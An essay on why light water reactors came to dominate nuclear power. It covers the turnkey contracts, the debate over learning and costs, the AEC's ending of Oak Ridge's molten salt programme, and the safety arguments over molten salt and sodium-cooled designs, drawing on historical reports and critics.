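By 1962 American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors. The small light water plants already built cost too much, utilities did not want to risk paying for large ones, and the Atomic Energy Commission did not want to subsidise them. That changed, according to Montgomery and Quirk's *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978), when Congress's atomic energy committee set aside $20 million to help build commercial-size plants and Westinghouse sold two at fixed prices. Under these "turnkey" contracts, the manufacturer designed and built the plant, took it through licensing, and handed it over ready to run. With the subsidy deducted, the utilities paid about $180 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $110 to $160 for coal plants.

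In December 1963 GE agreed to build a boiling water plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for $132 per kilowatt with no subsidy. GE promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 per cent less than the AEC had quoted the year before. Coal executives said GE had priced the plant below cost, while GE said it would make a small profit if nothing unforeseen went wrong. By mid-1966 utilities had signed fixed-price turnkey contracts for 13 plants. Montgomery and Quirk report general agreement that the manufacturers spent far more on these plants than the utilities paid. GE stopped offering fixed prices in June 1966.

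Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a promising technology to do much the same, subsidising its first customers and earning the money back later. Light water reactors had two rich owners, each with a large electrical equipment business. General Atomics, which specialised in gas-cooled reactors, also offered fixed-price contracts but was a much smaller manufacturer.

The low prices led utilities to order 21 reactors in 1966 and another 31 in 1967. At the end of 1967 the country had nine nuclear power units in operation, with an average capacity of about 112 MW. Bupp and Derian, whose figures Cowan cites, found that the average reactor ordered in 1968 was to produce 926 MW, more than four times as much as the largest light water reactor with at least a year of operation, which produced 200 MW. Utilities had little experience with plants of the size they were buying.

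Bupp and Derian think expectations of lower costs drove the rush to light water reactors. Manufacturers kept announcing that the next, larger generation would be much cheaper, and utilities believed them. By the time these claims turned out to be far from true, light water had so many orders that other technologies were well behind. According to Atomic Insights, a main theme of their book is that engineers settled on a single technology too early and then scaled it up too fast.

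Montgomery and Quirk judge the buyers less harshly. They find that utilities and manufacturers mostly made sensible, profit-seeking decisions on the best data they had, and that the market responded to new information. If they are right, Liebowitz and Margolis would call the outcome unlucky rather than avoidable, at least for the utilities. The government's decisions are harder to excuse, because the AEC had asked for more research before Shippingport.

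### What Cowan claims and what he concedes

Light water's head start could last only if experience made the design more attractive. Cowan cites Martin Zimmerman's estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 per cent, and completing the second cut it by a further 4 per cent. Suppose a first light water plant costs 100 and a first gas graphite plant would cost 90. After one light water plant is built, the next costs 88, so gas graphite, the better design, is already more expensive to order.

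Zimmerman's figures also suggest a limit to this argument. If most of the saving comes from the first two plants, gas graphite reactors could have caught up if somebody had paid for two or three of them. It would have been harder to match the navy's work on pumps, valves and fuel, or to win the same confidence from buyers.

Cowan says that light water "is considered" inferior, but concedes that nobody can prove it. His operating records, which run to 1987, are suggestive at best. On average, heavy water reactors had performed better than light water ones. Light water looked much better when each country was weighted equally, because Belgium and Sweden had done extremely well with it, but it still trailed heavy water. These averages do not account for differences in regulation. They also measure how reliably the plants ran, so they provide little evidence about which type was safer.

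### The case that merit decided

Touran's simpler explanation is that light water plants worked and the others struggled. GE's first large boiling water plant, Dresden in Illinois, started producing power in 1960 and ran well. In Massachusetts, ten utilities paid the whole capital cost of Yankee Rowe, a pressurized water plant that came in 23 per cent under its projected cost and reached full power in January 1961. When Oyster Creek came up for sale, a utility could look at two working light water plants but no comparable American plant of another type.

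The navy's submarine program also does not easily explain the boiling water reactor. Argonne, another government laboratory, developed it for power stations as a simpler and cheaper machine than the navy's reactor, although it drew on the navy's work on fuel and materials. GE's own naval project had been the sodium reactor, yet GE chose boiling water for its commercial business and built a test reactor with its own money. If GE had only been following its past experience, it might have stayed with sodium.

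Meanwhile, builders of other types ran into trouble:

| Plant | Design | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hallam, Nebraska | Sodium coolant, graphite moderator | The metal cladding around the graphite ruptured, and the expanding moderator closed off coolant channels |
| Piqua, Ohio | Organic liquid as coolant and moderator | Carbon deposits built up on the fuel, and control rods stuck |
| Fermi 1, Michigan | Sodium-cooled breeder | Part of the core melted; the plant ran again after repairs, with more problems |
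| Fort St. Vrain, Colorado | Helium coolant, graphite moderator | Long shutdowns; the owner closed it in 1989 |
| Advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs), Britain | Carbon dioxide coolant, graphite moderator | Construction ran years late; Dungeness B, ordered in 1965, first supplied power in 1983 |

The failures at Piqua, Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain cannot explain why a utility bought Oyster Creek in 1963, because they all happened later. Piqua's control rods stuck and Fermi 1 partially melted down in 1966, before Fort St. Vrain had been built. These failures may explain why nobody later switched to another design. Europe's commitment is even harder to attribute to the merits of light water reactors, because the United States signed its agreement with Euratom in 1958, before either Dresden or Yankee Rowe had run.

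### A worse design or less practice

Some of Fort St. Vrain's failures look like the ordinary problems of a new design. Shippingport had such problems too, but the government funded it and the Navy needed solutions. Fort St. Vrain's builders had one small predecessor to learn from, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and they changed three major parts of its design at once. They replaced the steel pressure vessel with a concrete one, the electric gas circulators with steam-driven ones, and the steam generators with a different kind.

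An earlier American gas-cooled project hardly counts as a trial. Congress ordered it in 1956 because British gas-cooled reactors were doing well. The firms that designed and built it had no experience with such reactors, its costs rose sharply, and the AEC cancelled it in 1966, just before fuel was due to be loaded.

Some water-cooled reactors also failed. Several companies and laboratories built reactors cooled by ordinary water that passed their steam through the core a second time to make it hotter. Some of the builders had plenty of experience with water as a coolant, but most of these plants performed terribly because of corrosion and erosion at high temperature. In 1961 a small army boiling water reactor exploded in Idaho and killed three men. Neither these plants' poor performance nor the accident put buyers off the standard designs, which already had enough support to survive some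 bad results.

However, lack of practice does little to explain why sodium-cooled reactors lost to water-cooled ones. The navy had given sodium the same chance as water. Before Hallam opened, its designers built a full-scale fuel-handling machine and ran it in hot sodium. From the mid-1960s the AEC put enormous resources into the sodium-cooled breeder, and several other countries had their own programmes. Touran notes that as of early 2020 only Russia had large sodium-cooled fast reactors producing commercial power. Given that much effort, the difficulty probably lies in the design, or at least in making it compete with water-cooled reactors.

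A poor first decade is not a good reason to call gas graphite and heavy water reactors, the two rivals in Cowan's argument, worse than light water, because both designs improved where somebody kept funding them. Cowan notes that Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, a gas graphite design, started very badly but were looking more reliable than other technologies from the mid-1980s. Canada kept building heavy water reactors and did well with them. Touran, who argues that light water won on merit, also says that very few reactor concepts have been definitively proven hopeless. Most teams whose projects ended thought they needed another five to ten years.

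### Did reactor costs fall with experience?

The reported cost of new American nuclear plants rose from $217 per kilowatt in 1972 to $560 in 1976, much faster than inflation, even though increasing returns should have made light water reactors cheaper as more were built. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the increase before 1970 to bottlenecks in construction, equipment supply and licensing. After 1970, they mainly blame changes to licensing that opponents of the plants had brought about, including environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. If they are right, builders may have been learning all along, while other pressures raised costs faster than learning lowered them.

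France is a better test because it had stable rules, centralized decision-making and standard designs. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Grubler (2010) found that costs still rose substantially, which he called "negative learning by doing". A related IIASA report, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, suggests that the cost of scaling up such a large and complex technology may be impossible to know in advance.

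*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* used figures that France's national auditor published in 2012 and found a smaller increase in costs than earlier studies had. It also found that costs fell when builders repeated a reactor of the same size and type, though moving to larger reactors raised them. This may also explain what happened in the United States, where utilities moved from 200 MW reactors to ones of more than 900 MW so quickly that much of what builders had learned on small plants would have been of limited use.

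Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, argued that earlier studies had covered too few countries. They collected costs for 349 reactors, including ones in Canada, Japan and India, and found that the steep rise in American costs was not typical. The Breakthrough Institute, Nordhaus's pro-nuclear think tank, went further in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* and said it was extraordinary to claim that people get worse at building reactors the more they build.

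Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accused Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip of choosing data selectively and including misleading figures for early demonstration plants. They also objected to the use of "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built instantly and so built up no interest. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had conflated several things, including trends in actual costs and the gap between estimates and final costs.

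The objection about interest is a serious one for the United States. If a builder spends money evenly over T years at an interest rate r, compounded continuously, the total cost is the overnight cost multiplied by

(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke says that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, and that 150 to 200 months was routine by the late 1970s. He also says that overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive later plants. At 8 per cent interest, a five-year project costs 1.23 times its overnight cost and a 14-year project 1.84 times, so the elevenfold increase becomes about sixteenfold. French costs rose much less, according to the chart that AEI, a Washington think tank, published with the article.

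The starting point for the cost increase is also uncertain. Devanney's *Where did the turnkey contracts go* uses the same data to argue that the fixed-price plants were cheap, with only one above $2,000 per kilowatt in today's money. But if those figures are what the utilities paid, they leave out the manufacturers' losses, so the first large plants cost more than the figures suggest and the later increase was smaller.

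If light water reactors did not get much cheaper with use, learning alone cannot have locked them in. Buyers in the 1960s only had to expect costs to fall, and the fixed prices gave them a reason to. A competing design might have won orders once the real costs became clear, but by then hardly any utilities were buying reactors. In 1975 and 1976, American utilities ordered seven reactors and cancelled 16.

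## How the molten salt reactor programme was ended

Nobody finished developing a molten salt reactor, so utilities never had the chance to reject one. The AEC paid for nearly all the research and Oak Ridge did nearly all of it, so the AEC could end the work by refusing one laboratory's funding requests. It funded the sodium-cooled breeder instead, which was also commercially unproven. Light water reactors were a less direct cause. Private companies were already building them, and the AEC wanted a breeder because it expected light water reactors to become numerous enough to use up the cheap uranium.

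### From aircraft engine to power station

Ed Bettis and Ray Briant of Oak Ridge first proposed the molten salt reactor as an engine for military aircraft, because fluoride salts withstand radiation and very high temperatures. The laboratory's Aircraft Reactor Experiment ran for nine days in 1954. It produced up to 2.5 MW of heat, and its fuel left the core at up to 860°C. These figures come from the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *An Evaluation of the Molten Salt Breeder Reactor* (WASH-1222, 1972).

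By 1956 interest in nuclear aircraft was fading, and Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, wanted to adapt the reactor for power stations. He hired MacPherson to lead the work. In *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure*, MacPherson (1985) recalls that the AEC's reactor division never showed much enthusiasm. Weinberg needed all his powers of persuasion to get the first $2 million a year.

The AEC soon had more early designs than it could afford to develop. In 1959 it asked outside experts to compare three reactors with liquid fuel, and they judged the molten salt reactor the most likely to work. The AEC dropped the other two. The molten salt design the experts had assessed was a converter, a reactor that makes some new fuel but less than it consumes. From 1960, however, the AEC made further funding depend on whether the design could breed, or make more fuel than it consumed, which was much harder.

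### The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment

In late 1959 MacPherson heard a rumour that the head of the reactor division might pay for a few "quick and dirty" experiments at under $1 million each. As he remembers it, he wrote a proposal that night. He estimated the cost at $4.18 million, based on another reactor. The AEC accepted the proposal, but the estimate had doubled by the time engineers worked out the details. Under AEC accounting rules, the laboratory could build a reactor of up to 10 MW from its operating budget, which is partly why the experiment was so small. The reactor reached only 8 MW because its designers had miscalculated how well the salt would transfer heat.

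The fuel was uranium dissolved in a mixture of fluoride salts. A pump drove it through channels in a graphite block, where fission heated it, and then through a heat exchanger. A second salt carried the heat from the exchanger to a radiator, which released it into the air. The reactor had no turbine and made no electricity.

It first sustained a chain reaction on 1 June 1965, reached full power in May 1966, and shut down for good on 12 December 1969. WASH-1222 gives its output as the equivalent of 9,005 hours at full power on its first fuel, uranium-235, and 4,167 hours on its second, uranium-233:

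9,005 + 4,167 = 13,172 hours, or about 18 months.

That is 42 per cent of the 43 months between first full power and shutdown, but the operators spent about ten of those months changing the fuel and working back up to full power. Energy from Thorium's *History*, from a website that promotes the technology, gives a higher figure, reporting that a chain reaction ran for 80 per cent of the reactor's last 15 months on uranium-235. This was a good result for a first experiment of its kind, but it doesn't show that a power station could run for 30 years.

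Because the fuel was liquid, engineers could remove the uranium-235 from the salt chemically, in four days. They then ran the reactor on uranium-233, which no reactor had run on alone before. A molten salt breeder would have to run on uranium-233 because that is the fuel it makes from thorium. The AEC itself accepted that the experiment had met all its objectives.

### The gap between the experiment and a breeder

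The reactor that Oak Ridge wanted to build next was very different from the one it had run. WASH-1222 compares the experiment with the laboratory's concept for a commercial breeder:

| | Experiment | Commercial breeder |
|---|---|---|
| Heat output | 8 MW | 2,250 MW |
| Electrical output | None | 1,000 MW |
| Heat per litre of core | 2.7 kW | 22 kW |
| Steam generators | None | 16 |
| Thorium in the fuel | No | Yes |
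| Fuel processing | In batches, off-line | Continuous |

The last item in the table was the hardest. When a thorium atom absorbs a neutron, it soon turns into protactinium-233, which has a half-life of about 27 days and decays into uranium-233. If the protactinium absorbs another neutron while it is still in the core, it is lost as fuel. Fission fragments also absorb neutrons, and the breeder had few to spare. Its designers calculated a breeding ratio of 1.06, meaning it would make 106 new fuel atoms for every 100 it consumed.

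To keep that margin, a chemical plant next to the reactor would have to continuously draw off salt, remove the protactinium and waste, and return the salt. Oak Ridge had demonstrated the basic chemistry in the laboratory but had never run the whole process on a working reactor. One step used liquid bismuth, which is hard to contain in most structural metals.

### Milton Shaw and the sodium breeder

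The AEC committed itself to breeders in a 1962 report to President Kennedy. MacPherson was surprised by how well the report treated his molten salt reactor, which got about 60 per cent as much favourable space as the sodium-cooled breeder. The AEC's sodium specialists immediately proposed a large programme. Oak Ridge decided to wait until its experiment had run successfully, which seemed prudent. By then, the sodium programme was so big and expensive that nobody at the AEC wanted to pay for a competitor. Cowan describes light water reactors getting a similar head start, but the sodium breeder gained its lead within a single agency's budget.

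Milton Shaw, who took over the AEC's reactor division in 1964, had worked for Rickover on the navy's reactors and led the Shippingport team, according to *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (Rofer, 2015). Cheryl Rofer, a chemist, was a young employee of the reactor division at Los Alamos, another government laboratory, when the AEC dissolved that division in the late 1960s. In her account, Shaw brought the navy's methods with him: a single goal, a single design and tight control from the top. The national laboratories were used to planning their programmes in consultation with the AEC and exploring several designs at once. Shaw installed a manager at Argonne who reported directly to him. Argonne's director, Albert Crewe, objected in 1967 that the laboratory's purpose was "not to build submarines but to produce knowledge".

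In 1972 the AEC was still spending $5 million a year on the molten salt breeder. It also gave Oak Ridge more money for gas-cooled reactors that year, according to Johnson and Schaffer, who wrote the laboratory's official history for its fiftieth anniversary. Rofer therefore overstates the shift in saying that from about 1968 Shaw's division put all its resources into the sodium breeder and abandoned everything else. But MacPherson says the sodium programme was heading for about $400 million a year by 1975, 80 times what the AEC spent on molten salt in 1972.

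The technical case for preferring sodium was respectable. According to *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019), the AEC expected the United States to have 1,000 reactors by 2000. The country had nine at the end of 1967, so the number would have had to double about every five years. Each new breeder needs a first load of fuel, and on Oak Ridge's own figures a molten salt breeder would take 22 years to produce enough spare fuel to start another. Sodium-cooled fast-neutron reactors promised a larger surplus. But sodium had a poor record in the *Seawolf* and at Fermi 1, so anyone worried about relying on one design had good reason to keep a second one going.

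### Two orders to stop

At Christmas 1969, days after the experiment shut down, the government's budget office ordered cuts across Oak Ridge, and the molten salt programme lost two-thirds of its money. Johnson and Schaffer blame the AEC's determination to build the sodium breeder, but they also describe wider pressure on science funding during the Vietnam War. The laboratory's staff fell from nearly 5,500 in 1968 to fewer than 3,800 in 1973.

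In 1972 Oak Ridge asked for $350 million over 11 years to develop and build a demonstration breeder. That averaged $32 million a year, six times what the molten salt programme was getting but less than a tenth of what the sodium programme would soon spend. The AEC refused, and in January 1973 it ordered the laboratory to end all molten salt work within three weeks.

A year later the government started paying for the work again. MacPherson says he never understood why, while Johnson and Schaffer connect it with the energy crisis of late 1973. Oak Ridge then submitted a larger plan, costing about $720 million, and the government turned that down too. The final order to stop came in 1976, "for budgetary reasons". Published dates for the end of the programme differ because there were two orders to stop. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Time Warp*, a short article on the experiment, gives 1973,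 while MacPherson and the official history give 1976.

The second order also makes it hard to attribute the programme's end entirely to Shaw and the AEC. Congress had broken up the AEC by then, and the agency that inherited its reactor research made the same choice.

### The technical objections

Shaw's division wrote WASH-1222 in September 1972 as part of a federal study of energy research. Oak Ridge's programme directors, Rosenthal, Haubenreich and Briggs (1972), in *The Development Status of Molten-Salt Breeder Reactors*, had published their own report a month earlier. The division was therefore assessing a competitor to its main project, though it was specific about what was wrong. MacPherson replied 13 years later that Oak Ridge had since solved several of the problems:

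| Problem in WASH-1222 | MacPherson's answer |
|---|---|
| Tellurium, a product of fission, had apparently caused small cracks in the reactor's nickel alloy | Keep about 2 per cent of the uranium in a different chemical form, which controls the attack |
| Radiation weakened the same alloy | Use a modified alloy, and still limit the vessel's exposure |
| Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, could escape through hot metal | Use a different salt in the second loop, which captures it |
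| Nobody had run the continuous fuel plant | Build a converter first, and add the plant decades later if needed |
| Crews would have to repair highly radioactive equipment by remote control | Still a problem, though robots might help |
| Large pumps and steam generators did not exist | Still at a "primitive" stage |

MacPherson doesn't answer the objection about graphite, which in the planned breeder would have needed replacing about every four years. The solutions he gives for the alloy and tritium problems came from later research at Oak Ridge, so WASH-1222 could have been fair when the division wrote it but out of date by 1976. He did not believe anyone in the government had reviewed that research. But no molten salt reactor ran in the United States after 1969, so nobody had tested the solutions together in a working plant. MacPherson himself expected any new programme to run into further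 difficulties.

WASH-1222 concluded that solving the problems would take continued research. It said that a decision on the next stage should wait for evidence of practical solutions, a firm commitment from industry and, given the government's other commitments, assured funding. It did not recommend stopping the programme, but four months later the AEC cancelled the research that was supposed to produce the evidence.

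The division's reasoning on cost was weak. It estimated that making any second breeder commercial would cost up to $2 billion. Several AEC studies had concluded that the expected benefits of the sodium programme were large enough to justify a second breeder alongside it. The division set this conclusion aside because it depended heavily on guesses about plant costs 15 or 20 years later. That is a fair criticism, but the sodium breeder's costs were guesses as well.

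### Industry's interest

MacPherson complains that the AEC kept asking for evidence of industrial support and then ignored it. WASH-1222 does discuss that evidence. Two private groups had studied the molten salt breeder. The first, an engineering firm and five utilities, found the reactor's economics attractive in 1970 but had done little since. The second, 15 utilities and six industrial firms, decided in 1971 that the technology was ready for a demonstration plant. MacPherson repeats that conclusion but leaves out the AEC's qualification that the group could not predict with confidence how the plant would perform.

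The division also explained why more companies had not joined in. Manufacturers and utilities were already committed to light water, gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors, and nearly all their experience was with solid fuel. A liquid-fuel reactor would also leave manufacturers with no fuel rods to make and sell. The division added that the same considerations affected how much the government should spend, and that this spending in turn affected industry's interest. This is close to a description of lock-in, since companies held back partly because the government was spending little, and the government could cite their lack of interest as a reason not to spend more.

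Weinberg attributed part of the problem to training. He told the AEC's chairman, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, that the idea was sound but had "too chemical a flavor" for non-chemists to appreciate fully. MacPherson gives two main reasons for the programme's end. Support for molten salt was too local, because only people in Oak Ridge really understood the reactor, whereas the sodium programme was spending money in many parts of the country. The AEC also could not justify taking substantial funds from the sodium breeder to pay for a competitor.

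### Why Weinberg lost his job

Advocates of molten salt reactors often say that the AEC had Weinberg dismissed for supporting them. The main evidence is his memoir, *The First Nuclear Era* (1994). Hoglund (2010) quotes the relevant passages in *Why the Molten Salt Reactor (MSR) Was Not Developed by the USA*. Weinberg writes that Shaw had little confidence in him or in Oak Ridge because "we were pushing molten salt". An AEC official hinted that 18 years as director might be long enough. Union Carbide ran the laboratory for the AEC, and late in 1972 one of its vice presidents, John Swartout, told Weinberg he had to go.

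The official history lists Weinberg as director until 1973. The two dates are compatible if he heard the news in 1972 and left in 1973.

The cause of Weinberg's removal is less certain. In the quoted passages he describes Shaw's hostility and then his own removal, but he doesn't say that one led to the other. Hoglund concludes that Weinberg lost his job for supporting both molten salt and greater reactor safety. Another advocate, writing on the Nuclear Green blog, attributes it to the argument over safety. Both explanations are plausible, but neither writer provides a letter or an order that would show why he was removed.

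Weinberg also wrongly says in the memoir that when Shaw took charge, the AEC had already made the sodium breeder its main goal at President Nixon's direction. Shaw took charge in 1964, and Nixon did not become president until 1969. Nixon strongly backed the sodium breeder in 1971, but by then the AEC had favoured it for years.

Rofer worked from public sources, which suggest that Seaborg and most of the other commissioners probably approved of Shaw's decision to concentrate on sodium. She says that explaining why he made it would take more detailed research in the AEC's archives. There is good documentary evidence of where the money went and of the division's technical objections, but the accounts of Shaw's motives rest on memoirs and inference.

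### Safety research and the end of the AEC

Shaw's division also paid for research on the safety of light water reactors. Engineers worried most that a pipe would break and the cooling water would escape, leaving decay heat to melt the core. They planned a test facility in Idaho to study this. Rofer says the division repeatedly redirected the work there, then cut safety research at the laboratories and later ended it. In her account, officials thought the navy's good record showed that the problem was under control, or that industry could do whatever research remained. She gives no budget figures. Johnson and Schaffer say companies shared the cost of some safety work with the AEC in the late 1960s, including tests of the thick steel used in reactor vessels.

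In 1972 the AEC held public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which were meant to get water back into the core after such a break. Oak Ridge took part. Rofer says some of the scientists who had lost their safety research took their concerns and expertise to outside groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists. The AEC was in an awkward position because it was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

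In 1974 Congress passed a law that split the AEC in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, both opening in 1975. Rofer calls the cut in safety research "the final straw". Johnson and Schaffer mention a broader loss of public confidence, over nuclear waste and the health effects of radiation as well as accidents. This seems a more likely explanation for the end of such a large agency.

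Rofer also suggests that continued research might have led to changes in time to prevent the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. This is speculation, and it is weaker for Fukushima, where the cooling failed because the plant lost power, not because a pipe broke.

### The Clinch River breeder

The sodium programme was meant to lead to a demonstration plant at Clinch River, next to Oak Ridge. In 1971 the AEC expected it to cost $400 million, and utilities promised $257 million of that. The Oak Ridge laboratory, whose own breeder was losing its funding, did some of the engineering research for the sodium reactor, including tests of coolant flow and of materials for the steam generator.

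The project lasted eight years longer than the AEC. Henry Sokolski, who worked for a senator trying to stop it, says that by the early 1980s the projected cost had risen to 20 times the original estimate, which would be about $8 billion. He also describes a government test, which he learned of from an unnamed congressional aide, in which concrete exploded on contact with hot sodium, which meant the plant would need an expensive steel lining. In 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding, and Congress ended the project.

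By then the original reason for the project had largely disappeared. Uranium had turned out to be plentiful, and the United States had only 103 reactors in 2000, not 1,000. Many people also worried that a breeder would make it easier to obtain plutonium for weapons. In 1985 MacPherson thought nobody would need a breeder before 2035. He now recommended a simple molten salt converter, much like the one the AEC's experts had assessed in 1959. If he was right, the AEC's insistence on breeding had made Oak Ridge spend years on a more difficult design than anyone needed.

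The failure at Clinch River did not help the molten salt reactor. MacPherson had a detailed 1970 estimate that put its capital cost within 1 per cent of a light water reactor's. But he said that after the cost of sodium breeders rose, people doubted the estimates for every advanced design, and only building a reactor could have changed their minds.

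## Were the abandoned reactors safer?

In June 1953, while developing the navy's reactors, Rickover wrote a memo to help officials judge claims about new designs. *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* (Rickover, 1953) describes academic reactors, which nobody is building, as simple, small, cheap and quick to build. It describes practical reactors as large, complicated, expensive and behind schedule, with engineers putting immense effort into apparently trivial items, especially corrosion. Rickover added that a designer can erase a mistake on paper, but a builder can't erase one from a reactor under construction.

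Safety claims have the same problem. People judge light water reactors by Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but they can judge an unbuilt reactor only by the hazards somebody has thought of. Running a small experimental reactor for a few years doesn't help much, because even a dangerous design would probably avoid a severe accident in that time.

The memo also offers some support for the abandoned designs. Rickover's example of an academic claim was a water-cooled reactor whose fuel would yield 10,000 megawatt-days of heat per ton, when no such fuel had passed 4,000. Touran, who republished the memo, notes that light water fuel now exceeds 60,000. Engineers achieved this through decades of work, and the abandoned designs never got as much.

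The fullest critical survey of those designs is *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021) by Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists. Lyman relied mainly on qualitative judgements because none of the other designs has safety studies as rigorous as those for light-water reactors. His overall ratings are therefore opinions, but he also cites many tests and calculations.

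### Molten salt: fuel that can drain away

The water in a pressurized reactor stays liquid at about 300°C only because it is under high pressure. If a large pipe breaks, much of the water turns to steam and escapes. The fuel salt in a molten salt reactor is liquid at 650°C and close to atmospheric pressure, so a broken pipe would spill it without blasting radioactive material into the surroundings. Holcomb and Tano Retamales argue in *Government Sector Activities to Reduce Thermal-Spectrum Molten Salt Breeder Reactor Investment Risk* (2025) that such a plant would not need massive structures to hold in pressure. They work at Idaho National Laboratory and favour the design.

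Two other features deal with overheating. Salt expands as it gets hotter, which pushes some of the fuel out of the core and slows the chain reaction. If the salt keeps getting hotter, it melts a plug of frozen salt at the bottom of the vessel, and the fuel drains into tanks below. The shape of the tanks prevents the fuel from sustaining a chain reaction, and the tanks let the decay heat escape. Ideally, none of this needs a pump or an operator.

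Lyman doubts that the plug would melt in time. He cites a 2013 study of a French molten salt design, which found that after a loss of cooling the core could reach 1,200°C, the temperature at which the researchers assumed the structure would fail, in as little as eight minutes. Other studies of the same design gave estimates of up to 22 minutes. By one calculation, the fuel would drain in 95 seconds, but draining could take more than 20 minutes if the plug only partly melted or solid fuel blocked the drain. A 2019 study concluded that a plug melted by decay heat alone was probably not feasible.

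These studies are of a fast-neutron reactor, which has no graphite to absorb heat, so Oak Ridge's design might allow more time. To address the problem, the French designers added drain valves that operators can open and a deliberate weak spot in the floor beneath the reactor. The company Terrestrial Energy dropped the plug and limited the size of its core, expecting natural circulation to keep it cool enough.

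The effect of expansion is also in dispute. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *MSRE's 50th* (2015), an anniversary article about the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, describes expansion as shutting the reactor down without operator action. Lyman cites a 2006 reanalysis that found that extra heat would not reliably reduce the power in Oak Ridge's graphite-moderated design and could increase it. European researchers turned to designs without graphite partly for this reason.

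### Where the radioactive material goes

In a light water reactor, most fission products stay inside ceramic fuel pellets surrounded by metal cladding. In a molten salt reactor, gaseous fission products come out of the fuel continuously. Operators have to bubble helium through the salt to remove these gases, then store them until they decay.

One of these gases, xenon-137, has a half-life of under four minutes and turns into caesium-137, the main cause of lasting contamination around Chernobyl and Fukushima. Lyman points out that nearly all the caesium-137 comes from xenon that has already left the fuel, so developers' frequent claim that caesium stays dissolved in the salt applies only to the small share produced directly by fission. He estimates that in two months a 1,000 MW plant would send as much caesium-137 out of its core as Fukushima released into the environment.

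The caesium in that comparison would go into the plant's gas treatment system, not the open air. But it would be outside the reactor, in equipment that the plant must keep cool and leak-tight for decades. Moltex, another developer, puts its salt inside metal tubes that hold the xenon until it has decayed. This solves much of the problem but gives up the free-flowing fuel that attracted many people to the design.

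Lyman also expects molten salt plants to release far more tritium than solid-fuel plants. He sees low pressure as a drawback in a flood, because water can enter an unpressurized vessel more easily and could cause a steam explosion if it meets very hot salt.

### The Oak Ridge experiment, by its critics

M. V. Ramana, a long-standing critic of nuclear power, disputes that the experiment was a success. Ramana (2022), in *Molten salt reactors were trouble in the 1960s*, counts 225 shutdowns in four years, of which operators had planned only 58. The other 167 work out at one for every 79 hours of full-power operation:

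13,172 hours / 167 = 79 hours

Pipes leading to the charcoal beds that trapped radioactive gases kept plugging up, and blowers failed. Fuel drained through the freeze valve when it wasn't supposed to. The electrical system had 11 important failures, five of them caused by storms.

Ramana compares the experiment's 40 per cent operating time with the 90 per cent or more that American power plants achieve today. This comparison is harsh, because Lyman reports that even the commercial plants in the American light water fleet took three decades to get from 50 to 90 per cent. Many of the faults Ramana lists also concern reliability. A lightning strike that stops a reactor doesn't show that the reactor is dangerous, and he describes no accident at the experiment that harmed the public.

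His evidence on materials is more relevant to safety. He cites the cracking and radiation damage that WASH-1222 reported in the nickel alloy, and a 2018 review of possible materials in which scientists at Idaho National Laboratory could recommend only a systematic programme to develop a suitable one. Oak Ridge National Laboratory replies that its alloys largely dealt with corrosion, and that the cracking was manageable and for the most part eventually solved. Nobody has tested these solutions, or MacPherson's answers to the AEC, over the life of a power plant.

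Cleaning up the reactor has caused more problems than running it did. Workers drained the fuel into tanks and left it there after 1969. In the 1990s researchers found that uranium had moved out of the salt and settled elsewhere in the building, where enough of it in one place could have started an accidental chain reaction. Ramana puts the clean-up costs so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, dozens of times what the reactor cost to build. Oak Ridge still spends about $10 million a year managing the waste. Some of this cost comes from neglect, and a commercial plant would have to plan what to do with its fuel. But no one has yet shown where fluoride waste of this kind could go permanently.

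When Ramana wrote, nobody had run a molten salt reactor since 1969. China has since run one in the Gobi Desert, an experimental reactor called TMSR-LF1 with a heat output of 2 MW. It first sustained a chain reaction in October 2023, and its operators added thorium to the fuel a year later. By late 2025 they had reported converting some of the thorium into uranium-233, which the Oak Ridge experiment never attempted. But the reactor produces only a quarter as much heat as Oak Ridge's did, and it makes no electricity. It can supply new data on corrosion, tritium and fuel chemistry, but very little on how often a full-size plant would have a severe accident.

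Even supporters of the design are cautious about how mature it is. Holcomb and Tano Retamales say fuel processing would probably be the larger and more complex part of a breeder plant. They also call investors' scepticism about advanced reactors well justified, because the ones companies deployed performed badly.

### Sodium: a reactor that can slow itself down

A sodium-cooled reactor runs at about 500°C, and sodium boils at nearly 900°C, so the coolant can absorb a lot of extra heat before it boils, without being kept at high pressure. If the pumps stop while the chain reaction continues, the fuel and the metal structure around it get hotter and expand. The fuel atoms are then further apart, so more neutrons escape without splitting anything, and the power drops. If it drops far enough, natural circulation of the sodium can carry away the remaining heat.

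On 3 April 1986, Argonne's engineers tried this on the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II (EBR-II) in Idaho, which produced 62.5 MW of heat and 20 MW of electricity. In the first test, they ran the reactor at full power, switched off the main coolant pumps, and left the control rods where they were. The temperature rose quickly. Then the expansion reduced the power, and the reactor settled at a low level with its fuel intact. In the second, they left the pumps running but shut off the secondary cooling system, so the heat had nowhere to go. The sodium warmed up, and again the chain reaction died down without damage.

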